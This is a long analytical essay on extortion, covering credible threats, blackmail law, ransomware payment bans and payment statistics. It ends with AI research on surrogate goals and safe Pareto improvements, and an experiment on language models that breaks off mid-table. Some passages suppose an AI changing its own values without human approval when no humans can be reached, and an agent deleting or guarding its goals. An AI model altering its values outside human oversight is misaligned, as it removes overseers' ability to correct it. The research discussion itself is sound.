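The proof assumes that workers carry out their threats. One message is as easy to send as another, so even a slight preference for keeping their word is enough to make them do so. A slight preference for telling the truth would instead restore cooperation. But extorters, unlike honest workers, don't have to work for their pay, so a system that relies on reports may attract them.

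Real reporting systems rarely collapse completely, but people do misuse them. In the early days of eBay, sellers threatened to leave bad reviews of buyers who complained. Former Wells Fargo employees alleged that after they raised concerns about misconduct, the bank filed false reports about them with the industry's regulator, which made it hard for them to find other work in finance.

If later workers can investigate and find out how much work an accuser did, they can stop the extortion by ignoring accusations from anyone who did none. If the investigations are sometimes wrong, some work is still possible, but workers can extract more than enough to compensate them for their effort, so they may prefer investigators who are not too accurate. Investigating what the employer paid is less reliable. It works with perfect evidence, but with imperfect evidence it can fail completely, and even when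 it succeeds, workers must sometimes punish an employer who did nothing wrong.

The other remedy is for the employer and each worker to have further dealings with each other. Suppose that staying on good terms is worth $200 more to each of them than falling out. The worker would then lose $200 by shirking, and the employer would lose $200 by cheating him. They can also make staying on good terms depend on her refusing to pay for work he has not done, so that she would lose $200 by giving in to extortion. Barron and Guo find that these three incentives together can support work that takes up to $600 worth of effort, if the employer is patient enough. But communities rely on shared punishment mainly when people have few further dealings with each other, and in those cases this remedy offers little protection.

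## Laws against extorting and laws against paying

A community that punishes extorters with boycotts has to rely on what people tell it. A state can also investigate, imprison Alice, fine Bob for paying her, and require him to report her threat. These measures affect different parts of Alice's calculation about whether to threaten Bob.

Suppose the authorities catch and convict her with probability s, and a conviction costs her F. Her average profit per threat is then

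pD − (1 − p)qc − sF,

and her break-even compliance rate becomes

p* = (qc + sF)/(D + qc).

Harsher punishment raises F. Forbidding or delaying payment lowers p, the share of targets who pay. A duty to report raises s, because the police cannot look for an extorter they don't know about. It also helps later targets estimate q.

If a conviction would cost Alice $50,000 and she always carries out her threats, a 0.5% chance of conviction raises her break-even rate from a third to a half. At 2%, the expected penalty equals her $1,000 demand, and she breaks even only if everyone pays.

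Punishment also works well against bluffers, as long as the law punishes the demand itself. If Alice follows through only 12% of the time, a 0.5% chance of conviction raises her break-even rate from 5.7% to 29%. In English law, under the Theft Act 1968, anyone who makes an "unwarranted demand with menaces" for gain commits blackmail, whether or not they carry out the threat, and can go to prison for up to 14 years.

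### Why blackmail is a crime

Destroying Bob's money would be a crime even if Alice demanded nothing. The law against blackmail over a secret is harder to explain. If Alice learns that Bob is having an affair, she may lawfully tell his wife or ask him for $1,000. But if she asks for $1,000 in return for not telling, she commits a crime.

William Landes and Richard Posner, in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975), treat the blackmailer as someone who enforces the law for profit. A state can deter an offence cheaply by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. For example, if an offence does $1,000 of harm and the police catch one offender in ten, a $10,000 fine makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. But an offender would pay a blackmailer almost $10,000 to avoid that fine, so blackmailers would look for offenders. If half of all offenders paid about $10,000, whether to the state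 or to a blackmailer, the expected penalty would be five times the harm. Blackmailers would also penalise conduct that legislators had chosen not to outlaw, such as adultery. The difficulty with this account is that the law lets Alice publish Bob's secret without asking for money, which may punish him more severely than paying her would.

Ronald Coase, in *Blackmail* (1988), stressed that blackmail wastes resources. Suppose Alice spends $600 investigating Bob, and he pays her $1,000 to keep quiet. The $600 is wasted because it buys information that nobody will use, while the $1,000 is only transferred from Bob to Alice. This doesn't explain why it is also a crime for Alice to blackmail Bob with love letters she found on a train. A defender of Coase could reply that an exception for lucky finds would be hard to enforce, since blackmailers would claim they found their information by chance.

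*Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (Lindgren, 1984) argues that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else. If Bob has stolen from his employer, the employer has a complaint against him, but Alice takes money for suppressing it. This explains why the employer may threaten to sue Bob unless he returns the money, while Alice may not profit from the same threat. The account is less convincing when nobody has a complaint. If Bob's secret is an embarrassing illness, it is hard to say whose leverage Alice is using, but most people would think this blackmail at least as bad.

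Laws against blackmail let Bob counter Alice's threat by threatening to report her. His threat is weak if reporting her would expose the secret, so English judges can keep a blackmail victim's name out of the press.

Punishment achieves little if the police cannot reach the threatener. Most of the criminal groups that attack British organisations with ransomware are based in Russia, so s is close to zero and a longer sentence hardly changes sF. TechInformed quotes the researcher Jamie MacColl, who describes the view inside the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, as "we can't arrest our way out of the problem". Governments in this position have turned to laws against paying, which apply to the targets.

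### Forbidding the target to pay

A fine for paying ransoms can make Bob's refusal credible, just as Alice's $600 deposit made her threat credible. With the fine, Bob pays only if the harm he expects to avoid exceeds the demand plus the fine he expects.

If Bob is sure that Alice will press the button, paying saves him $9,000. If the authorities detect one payment in four, the fine must exceed $36,000 to stop him. If she follows through only 12% of the time, paying saves him $200 on average, and a fine of just over $800 is enough. A ban easily stops payments to people who are probably bluffing, but a target who faces a serious and credible threat may still pay.

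Whether the ban deters Alice also depends on whether she can tell whom it covers. Suppose 60% of her targets would pay without a ban, and 10% of the targets it covers would still pay. Because she always carries out her threats, making them is worthwhile only if at least a third of her targets pay.

If the threatener can recognise the targets covered by the ban, she leaves them alone and threatens the others, 60% of whom still pay. The ban protects the people it covers, but it may do so by sending threateners to everyone else. If she can't recognise them, she decides based on the average payment rate across all targets. A ban that covers 40% of targets lowers that rate to 40%, so she goes on threatening everyone, and most of the covered targets suffer the full harm. Once the ban covers more than about 53% of targets, the rate falls below a third and she has no reason to threaten anyone, so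 the ban also protects the people it doesn't cover.

If Alice carries out her threats only 12% of the time, she still profits from extortion even under a universal ban on paying, because 10% of targets break the ban and she needs only 5.7% to pay to break even.

A ban on paying can also lower the chance of catching the threatener, because a victim who has secretly paid has a reason not to go to the police. And the threatener can demand more money for keeping quiet about the illegal payment.

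### Evidence from Italy and two American states

In 1991 Italy began freezing the assets of kidnap victims and their close relatives so families could not raise a ransom. The same law banned insurance against ransom demands. Freezing a family's assets creates a stronger commitment not to pay than threatening a fine does, because relatives who are willing to break the law may still be unable to find the money.

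Kidnapping for ransom became rare in Italy after the 1991 law. But by then it had already fallen a long way from its 1977 peak of about 75 cases, and the police had become better at catching kidnappers. It is therefore hard to say how much of the later decline was due to the law.

The freeze also gave families a reason to hide a kidnapping, and it did not prevent every kidnapping. In January 1992, kidnappers in Sardinia seized seven-year-old Farouk Kassam and later cut off part of his ear to pressure his family. He came home after nearly six months, and people still dispute whether anyone paid a ransom.

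North Carolina banned its state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware attackers in 2021, and Florida passed a similar ban in 2022. Neither law covers private companies. Attacks on public bodies continued in both states. In 2024, the group RansomHub attacked Florida's Department of Health and published stolen data after the department did not pay. Only a comparison with similar states could show whether the bans prevented other attacks.

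### The British plan

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban all public sector bodies, including schools, councils and hospitals, from paying ransomware demands. The ban would also cover critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). Medium and large companies could still pay, but would have to report attacks. According to CNA, they would have to do so within 72 hours and tell the authorities if they paid.

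The measures were not yet law when the government announced them. The Cabinet Office said they would go into a National Security Bill, and promised more detail in an action plan later in December. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the government gave no timetable and did not say how it would enforce the ban. According to a BBC report cited in Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, organisations that break the ban will face fines, and the ban will also apply when attackers only steal data and threaten to publish it.

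The government had consulted on these ideas in 2025. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, 72% of respondents supported the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered.

People who deal with ransomware for a living were more doubtful. *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (MacColl, Mott and Ellis, 2025) reports on a workshop that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, held with 38 participants during the consultation. Most came from industry, including insurers, law firms and companies that help victims respond to attacks. Some of them earn money from the present system, but their main objection does not depend on that. The objection is that most attackers break into whatever system they find open and only afterwards learn whose it is. Even an attacker who chose targets carefully would probably not know how British law defines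 critical infrastructure.

If so, attackers respond to the average payment rate, which the ban would barely change. Workshop participants thought British victims were probably less than a tenth of the world total, and the ban would cover only some of them. The Home Office also considered a complete ban, but by that estimate even a complete ban would leave more than nine tenths of the world's victims free to pay.

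If attackers learn to avoid covered organisations, other organisations may suffer. RUSI's *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals* (2026) gives the example of a local grocer who can no longer process card payments, and who is much less able to cope than a power company. The government has promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses with cyber security, which should reduce the harm but will not make these businesses unattractive to attackers.

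Workshop participants raised two other ways the ban could fail. Large private companies might pay through offices or subsidiaries abroad. And if an attack on a hospital put patients' lives at risk, the government would have to decide whether to enforce the law. Punishing a hospital that had paid to save its patients would not help them, so the government's threat to punish it is hard to believe, for much the same reason as Alice's threat. But if the government made an exception for emergencies, attackers could insist that a victim's case was an emergency and that the victim should therefore pay.

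The 2025 proposals would also have made victims outside the ban wait for permission to pay, with officials aiming to give a first response within 72 hours. Participants worried that a business could fail while it waited. But MacColl and colleagues also cite earlier research that taking time after an attack can make victims less likely to pay. This makes sense because a target with limited computation can use the time to check its backups and investigate what the attackers have. The December announcement did not mention this scheme or a later version that would have required victims to notify the government before paying.

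Participants liked mandatory reporting best. It can hurt victims in fewer ways, and several thought it should come before a ban, because nobody knows how many attacks there are or how many victims pay.

### How many victims pay

The available figures differ widely because they count different groups of victims. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) traces ransoms through public records of cryptocurrency transactions and compares them with attacks that criminals claim online. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) covers clients of one company that helps victims negotiate. The security company Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 people responsible for security or IT at organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year. DCOD (2026), a French-language security site, reports an analysis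 by Ransomnews of victims whose decision on whether to pay became public.

| Source | Victims counted | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Victims worldwide, based partly on criminals' claims | 28% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Its own clients, where attackers only stole data | 15% |
| Sophos, early 2026 | Surveyed organisations whose data the attackers encrypted | 48% |
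| Ransomnews, 2025 | Victims whose decision became public | Just under 8% |

The Sophos figure is high partly because it counts only victims who lost access to their data. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks surveyed, so these victims paid in about 27% of all attacks. This is close to Chainalysis's 28%, although some other victims in the survey may have paid without losing access to any data.

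The Ransomnews figure is probably far too low for victims in general, because organisations that pay usually have good reason to keep quiet, while those that refuse may want people to know. Ransomnews found a public decision in only 1,748 of more than 9,500 incidents since 2018, and 244 of those decisions were to pay.

Coveware's 15% covers the cases in which victims get the least for paying, because they can't check that the criminals have deleted the stolen data. A victim who pays for a decryption key can at least test it. The payment rate among all Coveware's clients also reached a record low in that quarter. It had already fallen to 23% the previous year, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*.

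The share of ransomware victims who pay may have fallen less than reported. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's rate as 63.8% for 2024 and 28.8% for 2025, but Sophos found a rate close to its four-year average of about 50%. Criminals claimed 50% more victims in 2025, but some of these claims were false, and some groups listed old victims again. False claims make it look as if a smaller share of victims are paying.

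The total amount paid has hardly changed. Chainalysis first estimated $813 million for 2024 and about $820 million for 2025, a rise of about 1%. It has since raised the 2024 total to $892 million as it identified more payments, and it expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million in the same way.

Even the lowest of these payment rates may be enough for attackers to profit. Chainalysis reports that the median payment in 2025 was $59,556, and that by early 2026 criminals could buy access to a victim's network for an average of $439. If that were their only cost, they would break even when one victim in 136 paid. If each attack cost them another $5,000 in labour and other expenses, they would need about one in eleven to pay. A ban that covers a small part of the market is unlikely to push the payment rate that low.

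A ban on paying could still change the behaviour of the organisations it covers. In Sophos's survey, 72% of state and local government bodies paid, more than in any other sector. If these bodies obeyed a ban and attackers learned to recognise them, the attackers would lose an unusually good source of income. Until attackers could recognise them, many of these bodies would suffer harm that they now pay to avoid.

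### What insurers and negotiators know

A family or a hospital may face extortion only once, so it has no past cases from which to estimate q or judge whether paying will end the extortion. A professional negotiator has seen many cases and may be able to tell Bob whether a threatener is bluffing, for a fee below the $880 that this information is worth to him.

In *Kidnap* (2019), the economist Anja Shortland describes how kidnapping insurers in the Lloyd's of London market provide negotiators to the families and employers of hostages. The negotiators know what kidnappers in a region usually accept. They bargain slowly and raise their offers by smaller and smaller amounts, so that the kidnappers conclude the money is running out. Insurers also tell clients to keep their policies secret, because a kidnapper who knew of one would ask for more.

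An insurer with many clients has one more reason than a single family to resist a high ransom, because paying it could make the next kidnapper expect as much. The same reasoning applies to extortion among the 100 shopkeepers, where Bob's refusal cost him $500 and saved the group $1,000. An insurer that bore the losses of 60 of them would receive $600 of the benefit, so it would gain from his refusal.

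Insurance can also make targets more willing to pay, because someone else covers the cost. A RUSI study that SecurityWeek summarises found evidence that ransomware attackers use stolen insurance policies to justify higher demands. But it concluded that the claim that attackers deliberately choose insured victims was exaggerated.

Experience does not help agents predict outcomes that nobody observes, such as whether an extorter secretly keeps stolen data. According to Coveware, many lawyers and other advisers told victims of the LockBit gang to pay, because LockBit seemed to have a strong financial reason to delete their data as promised. The same reasoning about incentives makes a kidnapper's promise believable. When police took down LockBit in February 2024, they found that it had kept the data. Advisers could have studied many earlier cases without learning this, because a victim cannot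 tell a deleted file from a hidden copy until someone publishes the copy.

Victims may also be dealing with more than one criminal. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records through the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate group had kept the victims' names and samples of the data. Coveware advises victims to treat unlikely outcomes as real possibilities, and many of its clients now seem to do so, since a shrinking share of them pay.

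RUSI's commentary still recommends that Britain encourage victims to consult accredited professionals, who can look for alternatives to payment and check whether the recipient is under sanctions. It argues that government alone could not provide this help on the necessary scale.

### Contracts that help the extorter

Alice needs to bind herself to an act that she would later prefer to avoid. Enforceable contracts can help her do this, and the act does not have to be harmful in itself.

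Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, study threats to give someone money. In an example from Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023), in *Game Manipulators*, Bob chooses top or bottom while Alice chooses left or right. Their payoffs, with Bob's first, are:

| | Alice chooses left | Alice chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob chooses top | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
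| Bob chooses bottom | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Bottom is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so she chooses right and each gets 10. Now suppose that before they play, Alice signs a binding contract to give Bob 2 if he chooses top, unless he pays her 3.

If Bob refuses to pay, the promised 2 makes top his better choice whatever Alice does. She can foresee this, so she switches to left, and he ends up with 6, including her payment. If he pays the 3, they play the original game and he ends up with 7, so he pays to stop her from offering him money. Alice could demand more by promising less. If she offers slightly more than 1 for choosing top, Bob ends up with slightly more than 5 if he refuses to pay, so he would pay almost 5 to prevent the offer.

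Alice's proposal is a threat by the baseline test, because declining it leaves Bob worse off than if she had proposed nothing. Yet each part of the proposal could be lawful, as with blackmail over a secret. Bob could protect himself by committing first to choose bottom, or to refuse any payment for choosing top.

In this example Alice gains even if Bob refuses, because she gets 12 instead of 10. An outsider could make the same proposal, but would lose 2 whenever Bob refused and gain 3 whenever he paid, so the outsider would need at least 40% of targets to pay to break even. Once Bob has refused, the outsider would prefer not to hand over the 2, so the outsider has to lock up the money beforehand with a notary or in a smart contract.

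The 2023 paper also simulated players who learn from experience instead of reasoning the game through. These players did not always settle on the predicted outcome, and in some cases an outsider would have done better by not making the offer. An extorter who relies on a target's reasoning can therefore lose money if the target reasons less than expected.

Smart contracts can also make an extorter's promises easier to believe. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) considers people who deposit money to help confirm transactions on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. An attacker who took control of such a person's account could threaten to trigger a penalty that destroys part of the deposit. The owner might be willing to pay but worry that the attacker would take the money and demand more. A smart contract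 could hold the ransom and release it only once the deposit was safe. Bhudia and colleagues find that in many such cases the owner does best to pay.

Courts refuse to enforce contracts made for a criminal purpose, but a smart contract runs without a court. The owner of the deposit still has to check the code, because if it releases the ransom even slightly too early, the attacker can collect the ransom and destroy the deposit anyway. An owner with a deadline and little knowledge of programming may not notice the flaw.

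## Redirecting threats to a harmless substitute goal

Refusal policies, reputations and laws can give Alice less reason to threaten Bob. If she threatens him anyway and he refuses, he can still lose all his money. A surrogate goal would make that outcome harmless. It is an extra goal that a principal (the person an agent acts for) gives the agent. The principal does not care about this goal, but the agent protects it as if it mattered, so threateners can target it instead of something the principal values.

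Suppose Bob lets an AI agent manage his money and answer his letters. He designs it to treat Alice burning $500 of her own money as exactly as bad as Alice spending $500 to press the button. She can now demand $1,000 and threaten to burn $500 if the agent refuses. If the agent pays 60% of the time whichever threat she makes, and she always follows through, the results are:

| | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $500 |
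|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | Alice gains $1,000, Bob loses $1,000 | Alice gains $1,000, Bob loses $1,000 |
| The agent refuses | Alice loses $500, Bob loses $10,000 | Alice loses $500, Bob loses nothing |
| Average | Alice gains $400, Bob loses $4,600 | Alice gains $400, Bob loses $600 |

Alice earns the same from either threat, but Bob loses $4,000 less on average if she threatens to burn money. He still loses $1,000 whenever the agent pays, so a surrogate goal does not stop extortion. But it can reduce his losses under other defences. Under graded refusal, where the agent pays one time in three, Bob's average loss per threat falls from $7,000 to $333. If the agent always refuses, Bob loses nothing when a threatener wrongly expects it to pay.

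According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 while working there. The name comes from Baumann's 2017 post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which gives the example of someone who fears death threats and so comes to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. Extorters then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening death. Baumann doubts that people could change their own goals like this, but suggests that strong reactions to burning flags or holy books may work in a similar way.

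### Giving Alice a reason to switch

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she expects to earn at least as much as she would by threatening to press the button. If the agent paid 60% of the time to stop her from pressing the button but only 50% of the time to stop her from burning money, she would earn $250 on average from the threat to burn money, and would go back to threatening to press the button. If it instead paid 70% of the time to stop the burning, she would earn $550 on average, and other people would have more reason to threaten Bob.

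It also depends on what the threat costs her. Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should be "threatener-neutral", meaning that it makes threatening the target neither more nor less attractive. If it made threats less profitable, threateners might punish people for adopting surrogate goals by attacking the original goal. Neutrality is hard to maintain because costs change. For instance, better mining could make platinum spheres cheap. Neutrality also fails if the law treats the two threats differently. In the earlier example, a 0.5% chance of a $50,000 conviction raised Alice's break-even rate from a third to a half. If the courts would convict her for threatening to press the button but not for threatening to burn her own money, the surrogate goal would lower the rate to a third again.

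When the two threats are equal, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) deals with this by letting the surrogate threat cost her slightly less. It calls a target's policy "α-concession-equivalent" if the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against the original goal that costs the threatener α times as much. If α is 1.25, the agent treats Alice burning $400 like her spending $500 on the button. She then earns $440 on average instead of $400, so she switches. But her break-even rate falls from 33% to 29%, so α should be no higher than necessary.

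How high α must be depends on whether Alice believes in the surrogate goal. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is only pretending and will ignore the burning. She then expects it to pay 54% of the time instead of 60%. She can match the $400 she would earn from threatening the button only if the surrogate threat requires her to burn no more than about $304, so α must be at least 1.64. If she thinks the chance of pretence is greater than one in three, no α is high enough, because she would earn less than $400 even if the surrogate threat cost her nothing.

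Bob could also just pretend that his agent has the surrogate goal. If Alice believed him, she would threaten to burn her money, and the agent could ignore her. If she saw through it, she would threaten to press the button. She would also threaten to press the button if the agent really had the surrogate goal but she thought it was a trick. In that case Bob would be no worse off than if the agent didn't have the goal, because the agent would still protect his money.

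An agent that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, since anyone who knows about it can use it to make threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the goal before adopting it. With AI systems, the threatener might check the agent's goals by accurately simulating it, or the designers could include the surrogate goal from the start. Someone who sends the same extortion letter to thousands of people is unlikely to check any recipient's goals, and will probably make a threat against their original goals.

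Bob also doesn't want his agent to spend his money preventing strangers from burning theirs. Baumann avoided this problem by choosing a platinum sphere of an exact size, because such spheres hardly ever occur unless someone makes one as a threat. Another solution is a dormant goal, which matters only when someone is threatening the agent. But the agent then has to recognise threats, and people often disagree about whether a proposal is a threat or an offer.

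### Threateners who still prefer the button

Some threateners gain something from hurting Bob that they would not gain from burning money. If Alice would pay more than $500 to see him ruined, she prefers the button even if the agent is equally likely to give in to either threat. A threatener who wants to make an example of Bob may also prefer the button, because burning $500 would show other targets that she keeps her word but probably would not frighten them as much as ruining Bob would.

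Alice could also threaten both the original goal and the surrogate goal. This is easy if one act damages both, as when someone who fears death threats chooses "prevent murder" as a surrogate goal. It can happen with unrelated goals too, because Alice may want to make her threat as large as possible. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that Alice can enlarge her threat by threatening to make a larger sphere or burn more money instead of adding the original threat.

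Surrogate goals are harder to choose when several people adopt them. If everyone in a family fears for one member's life and each adopts a different surrogate goal, a death threat still puts pressure on all of them, while a surrogate threat puts pressure on only one, so the extorter may prefer the death threat. If people with different concerns all adopt the same surrogate goal, each may have to pay to stop threats that would otherwise have concerned only others. Baumann proposes that everyone use a mapping that makes surrogate goals overlap as much as the original ones do. He does not know how people would agree on such a mapping, or what would stop someone from choosing a rarer goal to avoid threats.

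Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that an agent would not want to keep its surrogate goal. Once Bob's agent cares about Alice burning money, it has a reason to protect this new goal with a second surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are, though he concedes that a complete ban on changing them might block useful changes. An agent that follows updateless decision theory would not need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of responding to surrogate threats as if they were real.

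Baumann also considers a bolder version in which carrying out the threat would be good for the target. Bob's agent could treat a $500 donation to his favourite hospital as a disaster, so that Alice would threaten to donate the money. But unless the goal were dormant, the agent would try to stop ordinary donations too. Baumann thinks this version is especially likely to go wrong.

### Safe Pareto improvements

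A surrogate goal is an example of a broader idea that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) developed in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. In their model, several principals each send a representative to play a game. The principals trust their representatives to play well but cannot predict what they will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the principals can change their representatives' instructions in a way certain to leave every principal at least as well off.

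DiGiovanni gives a general definition. Let p be the strategies that the parties would originally have used, P the set of all the strategies they might have used, and uᵢ(p) the resulting payoff to party i. A change f, which turns p into new strategies f(p), is a safe Pareto improvement if

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p in P.

"Pareto" means that nobody ends up worse off. The improvement is "safe" because this holds whatever the original strategies were, so nobody has to estimate how likely each one is. Changing nothing would also meet this requirement, so *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) adds that at least one possible outcome must become strictly better.

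The two delegates who could each demand 60% of a resource provide an example. If both demand 60%, they get nothing and fight, which costs each side 50 points:

| | Second delegate waits | Second delegate demands 60% |
|---|---|---|
| First delegate waits | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| First delegate demands 60% | 60, 40 | −50, −50 |

Suppose the principals agree to replace the fight with a computer simulation of it, and tell their delegates to treat the simulation as a loss of 50 points for each side. The delegates then face a game with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands as often as before. But when their demands conflict, the principals now lose nothing. If the demands conflict 8% of the time, each principal gains 4 points on average, and both would gain at any frequency above zero.

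DiGiovanni calls this simulated conflict. In a version for countries, the two sides replace a war over territory with a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. They must agree on those chances, but need not agree on a fair way to divide the territory. DiGiovanni mentions two precedents, single combat and "counting coup", in which Native American warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

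The instruction to treat the simulation as a real fight is essential because the delegates would take more risks if they knew that a collision would only lose them the deal. Without the additional 50-point loss, a delegate should accept a collision risk of up to 20% instead of 10%, so collisions could become more common and the principals could lose some of their gains.

The example assumes that the delegates play two games the same way if only the names of the moves differ. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* states this assumption for games in which no move is always worse than another. The assumption is plausible for delegates who consider only payoffs, but a human delegate might find a simulated war less frightening than a real one, whatever the instructions were. Improvements can also be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under certain assumptions about how the delegates play,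 finding one is NP-complete, and so probably intractable in general.

DiGiovanni and colleagues study improvements that come from renegotiation. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs are negotiating over which values to give a successor. One demands 50% of the say no matter what. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if the first refuses. Each then agrees to compete for control without doomsday devices if their demands are incompatible, provided the other's strategy has a similar clause. The AIs keep their demands and still come into conflict, but they avoid the worst form of it.

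### Whether each side would agree

Everyone gains if all parties adopt the same improvement and leave their demands unchanged. But each party has to decide whether to adopt it without knowing whether the others will do both.

Bob has a reason to cheat. Once Alice is only threatening to burn her money, he could save $600 per threat by telling his agent to refuse every time. If Alice expects him to do this, she will threaten the button instead, so he has to convince her that his agent will refuse no more often than it would if she threatened the button. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence, meaning that a party's demands are the same as they would have been if the other side had not taken part. Bob's equivalent of a demand is his agent's rate of refusal.

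A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires a party to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. Suppose Bob tells his agent to refuse 40% of the time, whichever threat it receives, because he expects threateners to switch to burning money. He would have chosen 10% if he had known they would not switch. His agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. If Alice threatens the button, Bob loses $4,600 on average, instead of $1,900 at the 10% rate, so he would have been better off not knowing about surrogate goals. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether this stricter condition is necessary.

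Bob can keep demands from rising by giving his agent the surrogate goal first and then letting it decide how often to refuse. Unlike Bob, the agent minds if Alice burns her money, so it has no reason to refuse more often just because the threat is harmless to Bob. Alice might also find it easier to check the agent's goals than to work out what Bob would have done if she had not switched.

Participation independence applies only to parties who take part. A party that stays out might still bargain harder against someone who has adopted an improvement, because it expects that person to accept a fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out with an assumption about beliefs. A party that offers a fallback only if the other side does not bargain harder in response should expect the other side to comply, since bargaining harder would forfeit the fallback. This reasoning is weaker if parties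 base their demands on rough information, such as whether an opponent uses these methods at all, rather than the exact terms of the offer.

The parties may also prefer different improvements. One might want to settle a collision by simulating a fight it expects to win, while the other wants to toss a coin. If each insists on its own method, they have the same bargaining problem as before.

DiGiovanni and colleagues have each party offer a set of fallbacks instead of a single one. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 points and each demands all of them. Without a fallback, each would lose 50 points because their demands conflict. A side that gave in completely would get 0. Each side includes in its set every fallback that gives its opponent exactly 0 and itself at least 0. The only outcome in both sets gives each side 0, so they accept it and avoid losing 50. Neither side gains by provoking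 a conflict, because the fallback gives it no more than giving in would. If one side also offered a fallback worth 20 points to each, its opponent could demand everything, knowing it would still get 20 if their demands conflicted.

More generally, they show that under their assumptions each party prefers to adopt such a strategy, and no party does worse than if it had conceded fully to the other side. This prevents mutual destruction but may still leave the parties far from a good deal. The result also assumes that the parties commit simultaneously and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the published method offers the fallback unconditionally, so an opponent loses little by negotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional will solve this problem, but has not yet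 confirmed it.

Oesterheld has raised another doubt about the justification for these methods, which is that a surrogate goal may improve on what Bob's agent would otherwise have done without being Bob's best option. With the surrogate goal, Bob loses $600 per threat instead of $4,600. But if Alice can predict him well, he might lose even less by committing to refuse every threat, because she would then leave him alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues are trying to find a change that avoids this problem by improving every possible strategy, including refusing every threat.

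### Losing the option before anyone uses it

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, since everyone gains from them. But he worries that an earlier decision could make this impossible. Developers might sensibly prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans.

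A hasty commitment could also prevent threats from being redirected. An AI in a commitment race might bind itself to carry out one particular threat, which would rule out substituting a simulation or a surrogate. Or it might settle its demands before adopting a surrogate goal. Its opponent could then suspect that it had demanded more because it expected conflict to be harmless, and refuse to go along with the surrogate. If this suspicion is common, surrogate goals will work only for agents that adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

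The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out these improvements. DiGiovanni reports that models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with a lot of background material, though he bases this on experience with them rather than a formal test.

### An experiment with language models

In an experiment published in 2026, researchers tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing a threatener from burning money. They wanted each model to respond to someone threatening to burn $500 just as it would to someone threatening to spend $500 on harming the user.

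GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which people then checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary threat, the company will pay to spread damaging rumours about him if he refuses. In the surrogate threat, it will instead burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

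In early trials, the models had two problems even before they were given a surrogate goal. Some seemed never to give in to threats, so they already treated ordinary and surrogate threats alike and there was nothing to test. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often did so as frequently as with ordinary threats. The researchers suspect that pointless threats are rare in the models' training text, where a person who makes a strange threat usually has some reason to expect it to work.

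The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore ineffective ones, and gave examples of each. These instructions let the researchers compare the methods, but the results do not show how the models would respond to threats without them.

The researchers compared four methods:

- Prompting: a single set of instructions explains the surrogate goal and tells the model when to apply it.
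- Fine-tuning: further training on example answers teaches the model to give in to surrogate threats as often as it gives in to ordinary ones.
- Three steps: the model checks whether someone is threatening to burn their own money. If so, it rewrites the scenario with an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same amount, and then responds to the rewritten version with its usual instructions.
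- Three steps with fine-tuned translation: the procedure is the same, but the researchers train the model to do the rewriting.

For each scenario, they collected 20 answers and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They then averaged the squared differences over the scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points.

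Chance alone can make two identical behaviours look different. If a model gives in to both threats half the time, two sets of 20 answers will produce an average squared difference of 0.025, which looks like a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this error. If the corrected figure is negative, they found no difference beyond what chance would explain.

Their main results were:

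| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody made a threat | Effect on tests of general ability |
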